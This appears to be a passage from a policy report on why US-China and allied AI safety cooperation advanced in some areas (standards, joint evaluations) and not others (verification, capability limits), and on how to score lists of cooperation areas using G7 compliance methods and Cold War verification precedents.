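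Other evidence makes a large secret government project unlikely. It would have had to continue during the gap in official AI talks that Xiao described, although military or intelligence officials could have used their own contacts. Two governments could study verification sensors in secret, but using them would require installing them in data centres that private companies own, and many engineers would know.

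## Why some areas produced joint work and others did not

By December 2026, allied institutes had tested models together, and the American and Chinese standards bodies belonged to a committee that had published requirements for testing AI. The American and Chinese governments had no joint work on verification, research funding or limits on dangerous capabilities. Security risk, institutions, law and incentives could each explain this record. A good explanation has to account for differences between areas as well as between allies and rivals. Distrust of China, for example, cannot explain why allied governments also have no common limit on dangerous capabilities.

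### Four risks of working with a rival

Safety research with a rival could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues rate each of these risks for four areas of cooperation.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Helping the rival more | Exposing sensitive information | Opening for harm |
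|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

These ratings are judgements. *Protocols* are written procedures and good practices, such as company safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident. They carry the least risk because their writers mostly put existing knowledge into a shared form. The main danger is political, since states and companies have sometimes used standards bodies to favour their own industries.

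Verification also rates well because a check only confirms a claim one side has already made, so both sides can agree beforehand what it will reveal. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft carry only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the plane before take-off or supply its own plane. A partner in verification research could still plant a back door to fake compliance later. Developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws would make that harder.

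Evaluations are riskier because the techniques testers use to find the most a model can do could also improve a rival's products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival could do the same with a better technique learned from a joint test. Partners could also misuse shared infrastructure, although the others would be more likely to notice misuse there than in a private data centre.

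Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against working on the latter two.

### Whether the low-risk areas moved first

Between the United States and China, protocols did advance first. National standards bodies have reached level 3 (a joint output) on protocols, as have scientists and company researchers, with the Companion Report on AI agents. Verification has reached only level 2 (people met on it), among scientists. That is no higher than evaluations or infrastructure, which the paper considers riskier.

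So low risk correctly predicted one of the two favoured areas. This tests risk as an explanation more than it tests the paper, which appeared in May 2025 and did not forecast what governments would do.

The paper acknowledges that it leaves out the benefits of cooperation, which probably explain why verification lagged. A shared testing procedure helps testers immediately, whereas a verification mechanism is useful mainly when there is an agreement to verify. The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development. If officials put the chance of such a treaty at 5%, the mechanism would have to be worth more than 20 times its cost before research on it looked worthwhile. Their caution may also make a treaty less likely, because governments are less willing to sign one that nobody knows how to verify. Verification methods are also immature, so a first joint project would take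 longer to show results than a first joint guideline.

Risk explains what partners chose to do within an area better than it explains which areas produced joint work. Partners chose less sensitive subjects when the group was larger and trust was lower. The American and British institutes tested unreleased models for dangerous knowledge of biology, but only with each other. In the Network's agent exercise, nine members worked on fraud and data leaks, while three ran the hacking tests. The standards committee that includes China is drafting guidance on toxic text and false statements.

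This is close to what Bucknall and colleagues recommend. They point out that a test for biased or false answers reveals far less than a test for hacking. Their single rating for "evaluations" therefore covers both tests that rivals could run together now and tests that they may never share.

### Institutions with staff and a mandate

The areas with the most joint work had an organisation whose employees could do it as part of their jobs. The AI safety institutes already employed people to test models, and the ISO/IEC committee already had working groups and voting rules. A British ministry led the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. IMDA provided the secretariat for the Singapore meetings that led to the Companion Report.

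Governments may create institutions in areas where they already want to cooperate, so the institutions would be a sign of political interest and not a separate cause of joint work. This is probably true of the Network, which allied governments founded partly to run joint tests. It does not fit the ISO/IEC committee, which is older than any of the lists.

Staff time seems to have mattered more than a large budget. The Network ran its three exercises without any separately announced funding, but a verification project that needs new hardware, or a secure facility for testing closed models, would cost more to start.

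Even an institute with capable staff also needs instructions from above to take part in joint work. The US institute did not join the Network's last two exercises, probably because of the change of administration, although its staff presumably still knew how to run the tests.

No institution employs Americans and Chinese to do AI safety research together, and the American side may have fewer officials to arrange joint work. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) noted press reports that the State Department would close the office responsible for bilateral science agreements. Without that office, a scientist with a proposal would have to find another official willing to take it through the government.

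### The science agreement

The United States and China signed a protocol on 13 December 2024 that extended their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement for five years from 27 August 2024, according to Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that the agreement now covers only basic research and explicitly excludes the development of critical and emerging technologies. Beijing Review gives AI as an example of an excluded technology.

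The State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). A lawyer might argue that this wording still allows model testing, since testing a model is not the same as developing one. But American agencies now have to clear technical projects within the government first. The agreement also covers only cooperation between governments, as China IPR points out, so a company that joined a project would have no protection under it.

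### Rules on research money

Congress has also barred the Pentagon from funding universities' fundamental research with institutions on the Pentagon's "1286 List", or with anyone who works at them. The ban began with the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, and Congress extended it to 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). A Pentagon official can waive the ban in individual cases.

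On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to its blacklist (Li, *Pentagon Adds Many of Communist China's Top Civilian Universities to Blacklist*, 2026). Fudan had hosted the Safe AI Forum's meeting with Chinese scholars that March and supplies mentors for the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship. American researchers can still write safety papers with Fudan colleagues, but not with Pentagon money. In August the Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their ties with listed institutions or risk losing eligibility for federal research funds (Military Times, *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions*, 2026).

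The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, announced a similar ban on 8 July 2026. Quaggin (2026) explained in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the NSF had previously weighed each case separately. Under the new policy, senior researchers could not work with listed institutions on NSF-funded projects. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* says they also could not hold a post at a listed institution or accept research support from one during the grant.

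The NSF planned to ban collaborations with certain foreign institutions from 1 October, using 12 government lists to identify them. A *Science* excerpt in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* describes the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* warned staff that the ban would also affect work with former students who had moved to a listed institution.

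In May 2026, the White House proposed a rule that would extend restrictions modeled on the 2011 Wolf Amendment across the government. The amendment bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. Congress blocked the rule until 11 December, according to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026).

Bans of this kind do not stop all joint papers. A congressional report found that hundreds of NASA-funded publications may have breached the Wolf Amendment, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times.

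No AI safety project is known to have ended because of these rules. The nearest evidence comes from Weng Dongdong, a professor of virtual reality at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is on the Pentagon's list. He said American partners had ended ties with his university several times, according to Global Times' *Pentagon orders 30 universities to scrutinize ties with Chinese research partners* (2026). Timing also weakens the legal explanation, because the Network began its tests without China in 2024, before the Pentagon's funding ban and well before the NSF's. The rules may affect research more in the next few years than they have so far.

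### Export controls and shared computers

American export controls exempt technology from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it, as Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains. A joint paper on how to detect deception in a model would normally be exempt. Controls on advanced chips are more of an obstacle, because some safety research needs a lot of computing power.

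The US both loosened and tightened these controls in 2026. In January the Commerce Department's export office stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began to review each application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November it closed off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips rented in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that earlier guidance had allowed such rentals by treating computing power as a service outside the export rules.

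The new rule took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

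A small joint experiment would be well below this threshold. Kimpson's study of electrical current used a single chip, and two laboratories could repeat it with a few more chips. An international research cluster of the kind Bucknall and colleagues discuss might well exceed the threshold if Chinese companies took part. Singapore would be an obvious neutral host, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, with an exception for some American-linked parties. The same rule removed a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, which had been one legal obstacle to letting a foreign evaluator examine a closed model.

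The Treasury, which represents the United States in its AI talks with China, directed the drafting of the rule along with the National Security Council. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the curbs could test relations, but the curbs did not prevent the meeting. Officials evidently thought they could compete over chips and discuss AI incidents at the same time.

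Governments can also make exceptions where they want cooperation. According to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards. Standards then became one of the few areas with a joint output that includes both countries. The exemptions probably helped, but the law itself partly follows from political choices about where to cooperate.

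### A conference and its sanctions rule

Private organisations can restrict joint work too. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, announced that it could not accept papers from people or institutions on a US sanctions list. The change effectively excluded companies such as Huawei, according to the Reuters report *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (The Standard, 2026).

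Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott within days. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference and said it would no longer count the year's NeurIPS papers as representative work in its evaluations. The organisers apologised the same day, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and changed the text, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026).

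The dispute has no documented effect on a safety paper, but it shows how easily a legal precaution can disrupt the publication of joint experiments. Two months later, Huawei employees took part in the Singapore Consensus, where no such rule applied.

### Signing compared with doing the work

Signing a list takes a few days of a scientist's time and creates no further obligation. A joint experiment takes months and needs money, and the NSF's policy also requires a declaration that no listed institution is involved. The new rules therefore make joint experiments harder without affecting signatures, because people can attend a meeting in Singapore and sign a statement without an NSF project.

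Researchers want publications and useful colleagues, and they can usually find both more easily at home or in an allied country. A Chinese researcher has more reason to go abroad if a foreign group has rare expertise, but less if the resulting paper no longer counts in evaluations.

Companies gain most from common standards, which help them sell in several markets. A limit on dangerous capabilities would restrict what they can build. Companies may also find it easier than their governments to sign an international text. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, signed the company commitments in Seoul although China did not sign the governments' statement.

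Governments can announce a dialogue at a summit without appointing anyone to run it. The benefits of safety research also spread to countries that did not pay for it, so each government has some reason to wait for another to fund the work. Incident warnings, however, directly and quickly benefit the country under attack, which may be why the two governments agreed on a channel before they had any joint research.

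### The case against cooperating with a rival

Some American politicians think scientific cooperation with China is unwise even where it is possible. In May 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, and Senator Jim Banks proposed a law that would ban federal research money for joint projects with listed organisations. It would cover coauthored studies, shared data and staff exchanges, according to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds* (2026). They argue mainly that China deliberately uses civilian research to strengthen its armed forces. Even an American scientist who trusts a Chinese colleague cannot control what the colleague's university does with the results.

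The argument is stronger for AI safety than for many other sciences. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it a better military tool, and the country with the best models has more to lose from sharing its knowledge. Military Times mentions a Reuters investigation into how Chinese military researchers used the outputs of American AI models to train their own systems. The investigation supports the claim that China's military wants American AI, but researchers can collect a model's outputs without a joint project, so a ban on coauthorship would not stop them.

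Supporters of cooperation reply that the two countries can choose topics narrowly. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, documents from both countries call for users to know more about how an AI system works. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the Trump administration has since withdrawn one of the most important American documents, so the overlap may have shrunk.

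Opponents of broad bans also think isolation harms security. China Daily reported that the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, told the White House that knowing less about Chinese science would harm national security in the long run. This applies to AI safety if Chinese laboratories find dangerous behaviour or useful safeguards and isolation delays Americans in learning about them.

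The funding rules restrict work mostly according to the partner, so a Pentagon-funded study with Fudan on the wording of incident reports is as unacceptable as one on chip design. Bucknall and colleagues would treat those two studies very differently because they assess risk mostly by subject. Their approach fits the risks better where the work uses only public knowledge. For shared computers or closed models, it makes more sense to assess risk by partner, because the danger depends on what the partner does with its access.

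Limiting cooperation to the safest subjects also has a drawback, because those subjects tend to be the furthest from severe risks. Agreement on how to document a chatbot test would do little to prevent a biological attack. Supporters would have to show that such work leads to something more useful, for example by building enough trust for a sealed test of a harmless model. Moolenaar and Banks's bill allows waivers for important security, scientific or public health reasons, with notice to Congress. If the bill became law, the government's decision on a waiver for a small safety study would show whether it accepts the case for narrow cooperation.

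### How well each explanation fits

In the table, an explanation fits an area if someone who accepted it would have expected that area's record. The numbers are levels of follow-through by December 2026.

| Area and level | Security risk | Institutions and money | Law | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods: allies 3, US and Chinese scientists 2, the two governments 1 | Fits: allies had less to fear | Fits: institutes had staff | Fails: China was absent before most of the rules | Fits: institutes wanted better methods |
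| Standards and safety practices: standards bodies 3, US and Chinese scientists 3 | Fits: lowest risk | Fits: a standing committee and a secretariat | Fits: exemption for standards work | Fits: companies sell abroad |
| Shared review of evidence: experts 3 | Fits: uses published research | Fits: a British ministry organised it | Fits: published research is exempt from export controls | Fits: governments need not accept every finding |
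| Incident warnings: the two governments 2 | Partly: a warning admits a failure, but both agreed | Fails: no agency named | No bearing | Fits: direct benefit and a summit result |
| Verification: allied researchers 3, US and Chinese scientists 2, the two governments 0 | Fails: low risk but little joint work between rivals | Partly: allied researchers managed with a small team | Partly: touches controlled chips | Fits: no treaty to verify |
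| Joint research funding: allies at least 1, US and Chinese scientists 1, the two governments 0 | Not rated | Fits: nobody to run a fund | Partly: limits US money for Chinese partners | Fits: others benefit without paying |
| Limits on capabilities: allies 2, US and Chinese scientists 2, the two governments 0 | Fails: allies have none either | Fits: no body with power to set them | Fails: no rule forbids them | Fits: developers would lose freedom |
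| Secure evaluation infrastructure: allies at least 1, US and Chinese scientists 2, the two governments 0 | Partly: allies have built little too | Fits: no joint owner or budget | Partly: recent, and affects only large clusters | Fits: institutes already have their own tools |

Differences in incentives could explain the outcomes in all eight areas, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because one can nearly always find a suitable incentive afterwards. If work on verification had progressed first, for example, one could have said that both governments wanted to be ready for a treaty. Differences in institutions could explain the outcomes in six areas, and anyone can check beforehand whether an organisation has the staff and mandate for the work. Funding adds little support for the institutional explanation because a joint fund would itself be an institution.

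Institutions are a weaker explanation for who takes part. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has released safety commitments for Chinese companies, and two of its staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus, so the Network could have invited people from China. Political distrust is a more likely reason they were absent from the tests.

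## How to score a list of cooperation areas

For decades, researchers have scored governments on whether they keep the promises they make at summits. Anyone scoring a list of AI cooperation areas can use much of the same method, but governments can get high summit scores while doing little together.

### How coders score the G7

The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has reported on the G7's promises every year since 1996. Its rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Coders first search the summit documents for commitments, which must be collective and fairly precise promises of future action. The verb "pledge" counts, but "welcome" and "urge" do not. Many items on lists of AI cooperation areas would fail at this stage, including those that the leaders in Seoul worded as possibilities.

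The group then selects some of the commitments and gives each member a score for each one:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work still in progress
- −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite

Written guidelines explain what each score requires. For example, if the leaders promise to attend a later summit, a member gets +1 if its leader goes, 0 if a deputy goes, and −1 if it sends a lower official or nobody. The group converts an average score *s* into a percentage by calculating 100 × (*s* + 1)/2, so 0 becomes 50%.

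Coders usually look at the year or so between summits. They do not need proof that the promise caused the action. A government that had already ratified a treaty gets +1 for promising to ratify it, provided it does not withdraw. If coders exhaust their sources and find nothing, they give −1, the same score as for doing the opposite of what was promised. That would be too harsh for US–China work on verification, where coders might find nothing because the work is secret.

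The group also scores each member separately, so a commitment can reach 100% without any two members working together. The scale isn't suited to measuring joint work unless coders add a rule about who acted with whom.

### What the averages hide

The G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) assessed 20 of them and gave an average score of +0.61, or 80%. A member would score 50% if it half-kept every promise, or if it kept half of them and broke the rest, so the average does not mean that members kept 80% of their promises.

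France and the United States both scored 73%, with different records. The United States fully complied with 12 commitments and failed on three, including one to put maximum pressure on Russia. France fully complied with 11 and failed on two, including one to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals.

That roadmap was the lowest-scoring commitment, at 31%, and the members could complete it only by agreeing on a text. A commitment to promote investment in quantum technology, which each government could fulfil on its own, scored 100%. The 80% average combines both kinds of commitment.

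A high score on AI may also have little to do with safety. Scott writes in *G7 France* that the leaders made a record 70 commitments on AI, quantum and other digital technology in 2025. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed 20 commitments, including six of these, and the six had an average final score of about 91%. But the two on AI were about helping smaller companies adopt it and using it in energy systems. Both scored 88%, and neither included testing a model.

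Averages from different years are hard to compare because the promises change. The score fell from 92% for the 2024 summit to 80% for 2025, but members may have tried less hard or promised more. Averages for different subjects are hard to compare for the same reason. *G7 France* gives an average of 74% for 22 digital and AI commitments, against 78% for the G7's commitments overall, but the gap alone does not show which promises were harder to keep.

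### Promises that ask for little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the best-known objection to judging agreements by compliance. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and may choose ones that require little of them. They were replying to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little threat of punishment, and who had concluded that punishment matters less than technical help and openness.

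They compare this to school orchestras. Suppose a school board cuts rehearsals, and a board member finds no increase in wrong notes at concerts. She might conclude that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. To interpret the number of mistakes, she would need to know how difficult the pieces were.

For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is the *depth of cooperation*, or how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country would have done an amount *c* of something anyway, a list asks for *r*, and the country then does *a*. The country complies if *a* is at least *r*. The depth of the request is *r* − *c*, and the list's added effect is *a* − *c*, provided nothing else changed the country's behaviour.

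A list with higher compliance can have a smaller added effect. In one invented case, two institutes would have run four joint tests a year without the list, the listed target is four, and they run four. They comply fully, but the list has had no effect. In another, two institutes would have run one test a year, the listed target is ten, and they run six. They fall short, but the list has led to five more tests.

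Several real agreements resemble the first case. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases required by the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* describes how a climate treaty measured Russia's emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made large reductions.

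Downs and colleagues also argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model of two countries with high tariffs, a 5% tariff cut holds if cheating is punished for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. They restrict the argument to treaties that limit harmful behaviour, such as tariffs or arms build-ups. For AI, it therefore applies mainly to limits on dangerous capabilities, and less to joint tests, where an institute would gain little by secretly dropping out.

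### The replies

Under an International Monetary Fund rule, states promise not to restrict certain international payments. Beth Simmons estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In a reply, *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether the promise had changed behaviour or whether the states that signed were already inclined to comply. Her method reduced the estimate to 13 points.

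Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds later. They thought most of the gap between the two estimates came from other choices in the statistical models. In one comparison that held those choices constant, correcting for which states signed lowered the estimate only from 16 points to 13.

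They also point out that a government may act before signing an agreement because it expects to sign. The Network's pilot test is a small example, because the institutes timed it for the launch. A scorer who counted only work done after the Network's mission statement would miss the pilot, even though the launch helped bring it about.

Putnam (2019) argues that scholars overreacted when they stopped studying compliance, because this made it harder to see how law affects behaviour. That is a good reason to keep recording whether people acted on a list, and to record depth as well. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, did this simply, by scoring ambition separately. She asked, among other things, whether a commitment changed the status quo, and took phrases such as "We will continue to" as signs that it did not.

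The objection by Downs and colleagues is probably stronger for AI lists than for the payments rule. Signing a list of topics takes little political effort compared with ratifying a treaty. Breaking a treaty can also damage a government's reputation, while hardly anyone would notice if the signatory of a list did nothing. AI lists therefore do less to hold signatories to what they signed, and joint work that follows one is more likely to be work that would have happened anyway.

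### One invented list with three scores

A hypothetical list names ten cooperation areas. A few years after it appears, six of the areas have some joint output. The list contributed to three of those outputs, and one involves both of the main rivals.

| Question | Areas | Score |
|---|---|---|
| On how much of the list have people produced something together? | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| On how much of it did the list help bring about the joint output? | 3 of 10 | 30% |
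| On how much of it have the two rivals produced something together? | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The first score describes how active the field is. A foundation deciding whether to pay for another list needs the second score, because the other three outputs would have existed without its money. A diplomat who wants to know whether the rivals can work together needs the third.

None of the scores measures whether the list led the rivals to work together. A score for that would be 10% if their joint output is one of the three that the list contributed to, and zero if it is a standard they had started years earlier.

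The scores also depend on how the writers divide their subject. If they had split three of the successful areas in two, and each half had its own output, nine of 13 areas would count and the first score would rise to 69% without any extra work. If they had left out the four areas where nothing happened, the score would be 100%. A scorer should therefore choose the areas before looking at the results, and should compare lists only after checking that they are about equally difficult.

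### Grades for the real areas

The table places each main area at one of the five levels, from 0 (nothing found) to 4 (outside use), based on the evidence available in early December 2026. A question mark means the level is doubtful.

| Area | Allies | US and Chinese scientists, companies and standards bodies | US and Chinese governments | Added effect of the lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and joint testing | 3 | 2 | 1 | Moderate: the Network grew out of the Seoul summit, but the British and American institutes would have worked together anyway |
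| Standards and safety practices | 3 | 3 | 1? | Small for ISO/IEC standards, larger for the Companion Report on AI agents |
| Shared review of the evidence | 3 | 3 | 1? | Large: the International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit |
| Incident reporting and warnings | 2? | 2? | 2 | Small: summit politics and the incidents of 2026 explain more |
| Verification mechanisms | 3 | 2? | 0? | Small: the research began before the lists |
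| Jointly funded research | 1? | 1? | 0 | None visible |
| Agreed limits on dangerous capabilities | 2 | 2 | 0 | None visible beyond the meetings themselves |
| Secure infrastructure for evaluations | 1? | 2? | 0 | None visible |

In the middle column, the doubtful grades for incident reporting, verification and secure infrastructure rest largely on the Singapore meeting of May 2026, and outsiders do not know how much time the participants spent on each subject. The allied grades with question marks are minimums. For example, the ISO/IEC committee has started a project on incident reporting, and allied governments may have pooled research money without announcing it.

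The two governments' grade for standards and safety practices depends on Bessent's remarks about exchanging best practices. Their grade for the review of evidence is doubtful because they only nominated advisers, and the United States did not back the second edition. Of their zeros, the one for verification is the least certain because such work may be secret.

The three questions from the invented example also apply to this table. Four of the eight areas (50%) have a joint output of some kind. In three (38%), the lists contributed noticeably to at least one output. In two (25%), people or organisations from both the United States and China took part. The two governments have no joint output in any area.

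The first of these figures is the least certain. If better evidence raised the three doubtful allied grades to level 3, seven areas would have an output and the figure would be 88%. Correcting the allied grades in this way would not change the result for the two governments.

No area has reached level 4. That could change quickly if an outside organisation adopted the Network's guidance and said so in a test report.

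### How long to wait before grading

A year is too short for many areas. The Global Governance Program accepts that carrying out some commitments takes longer than the time between two summits. But a list with no deadline could never be scored as a failure. Two projects on nuclear testing show how long joint technical work between rivals took during the Cold War.

The first began in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on seismic monitoring. Seismologists have to tell the waves from an underground nuclear explosion apart from those of an earthquake. No country could do this well everywhere using only its own stations, so experts from both Cold War blocs, including Americans and Soviets, worked out how countries could combine their data.

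| Date | What the group did | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Began its meetings | 0 |
| 1978 | Published its first joint report, with a design for a global network of stations | 2 |
| 1984 | Ran its first technical test, with stations in 37 countries | 8 |
| 1991 | Ran a second test, in which 34 countries exchanged fuller recordings | 15 |
| 1995 | Began a full-scale trial of the system | 19 |
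| 1996 | Saw its work taken into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 20 |

People who ask for patience with AI lists can point out that negotiators did not use the group's work in a treaty for almost 20 years. For most of that time, nobody could know whether there would be a treaty. Anyone scoring the group against a one-year deadline would have repeatedly judged it a failure.

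However, the group produced its first joint design after two years, which would have put it at level 3. This supports allowing a long time for outside use but much less for a first output, and the Bletchley Declaration is already three years old. The experts also had a government mandate and met regularly, whereas the scientists who write AI lists meet about once a year and act in a personal capacity.

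Another weakness of the comparison is that slow work on AI evaluations loses value, unlike slow work on seismology. Seismic waves behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976, so the experts could keep improving the same methods. But a test for AI models may be too easy for the next generation of models before a second country has adopted it.

The second project, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, moved much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it, partly because Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out measuring methods together, and they did so at an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

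At each site, both countries' specialists measured the explosion from close by. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the size of the explosion could be estimated from how fast the cable shortened. The teams could compare this estimate with seismic measurements. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

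This experiment offers little reason for patience, since the two governments opened two of their most secret sites to each other within nine months once both leaders wanted an answer. It shows that a joint project can move quickly when it settles a specific dispute about an existing agreement. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI, so a similar experiment on data centres may have to wait for one, or at least for serious negotiations.

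Both cases are also successes that people remember. Many other expert groups presumably met for years without result, so anyone who studied only these two would overestimate how often years of meetings produce results.

Recent AI work suggests more practical deadlines. The Network ran its first joint test five months after the Seoul summit and published guidance within about eight months of its workshops. One ISO/IEC project took almost four years to reach a final draft. Two years seems a fair time to wait for a first joint test, paper or guidance document, and five for a formal standard. Verification hardware may need longer, but a joint experiment on a few chips should not. By these deadlines, most areas on the Bletchley and Seoul lists are ready to grade. Grading of the 2026 Singapore Consensus should wait until the summer of 2028.

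### Lists that have other aims

Joint work is the wrong measure for some lists. The Singapore Consensus is meant to inform research funding, and a national funder could follow its advice without any foreign partner. If China and the United States each doubled their spending on tamper-resistant models because of the Consensus, the list would have achieved a great deal but would still be at level 1. The G7 manual similarly notes that summits can be valuable for setting new principles or putting a subject on the agenda.

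Such effects also leave evidence, for example in calls for proposals. A scorer could ask ten large funders which documents they used when setting their priorities. Their answers would be more informative than a count of joint papers, although funders might name a well-known list that had not influenced them.

Recording agreement is a harder aim to judge, because a list achieves it as soon as it is published. A fairer test is whether the agreement lasts. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which is evidence that agreement among governments narrowed, even though the scientists kept working together.

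The measure should match what the list asks for. Countries can only create evaluations jointly by working together, so when leaders at the Seoul summit named that as an area, joint work became the right test. A research priority that one laboratory could pursue alone should be judged by funding and results. Organisers should state the aim in the list itself. Otherwise they could answer any bad score by saying they had wanted something else.

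### Rewriting a vague area so that anyone can check it

Commitments are much easier to grade this way when they include details such as a target, a timetable, a sum of money or a named organisation. The G7 manual calls these details *compliance catalysts*, meaning that they guide governments in carrying out the commitment. Few items on the AI lists contain any.

The example below is an invented version of one area from the Seoul statement of intent, the joint creation of evaluations and data sets. None of the organisations has agreed to this version, and the sums and dates are only illustrations.

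| Element | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Owner | The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which names one official as responsible |
| Participants | One university laboratory in the United States and one in China |
| Output | 100 everyday tasks, in English and Mandarin, that test whether AI agents leak personal data. Each laboratory runs every task ten times in each language on the same two downloadable models. Both publish their code and results. |
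| Budget | 600,000 US dollars from private funders, half for each laboratory |
| Dates | Tasks agreed by 30 June 2027, results published by 31 March 2028 |

Each laboratory would make 4,000 runs (100 tasks in two languages, with two models and ten attempts per combination). The work requires no secret knowledge, and the Korean and Singaporean institutes have already shown how to design such tasks. With private money, the project would avoid the American rules on federal research funds, but the participants would still have to check other legal limits.

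Outsiders should be able to see the output. Downs and colleagues describe how oil tankers often ignored international limits on dumping oil at sea. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. There is no equivalent of detention for a laboratory that misses a deadline, but published results would at least make it obvious whether the laboratories had done the work.

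Precise wording also has a drawback. The G7 manual warns that governments may do just enough to meet a specific, short-term commitment without dealing with the underlying problem. For instance, the laboratories could write 100 easy tasks. To discourage this, the owner could ask an outside tester to review the tasks before the first deadline and publish the review.

Before work begins, the owner should also record any earlier collaboration between the two laboratories and any plans for a similar test, so that it is easier to judge what the project added. If the laboratories only meet and agree on the tasks, the area stays at level 2. If both publish comparable results by 31 March 2028, it reaches level 3 for American and Chinese scientists. It reaches level 4 when a tester outside the project uses the tasks.
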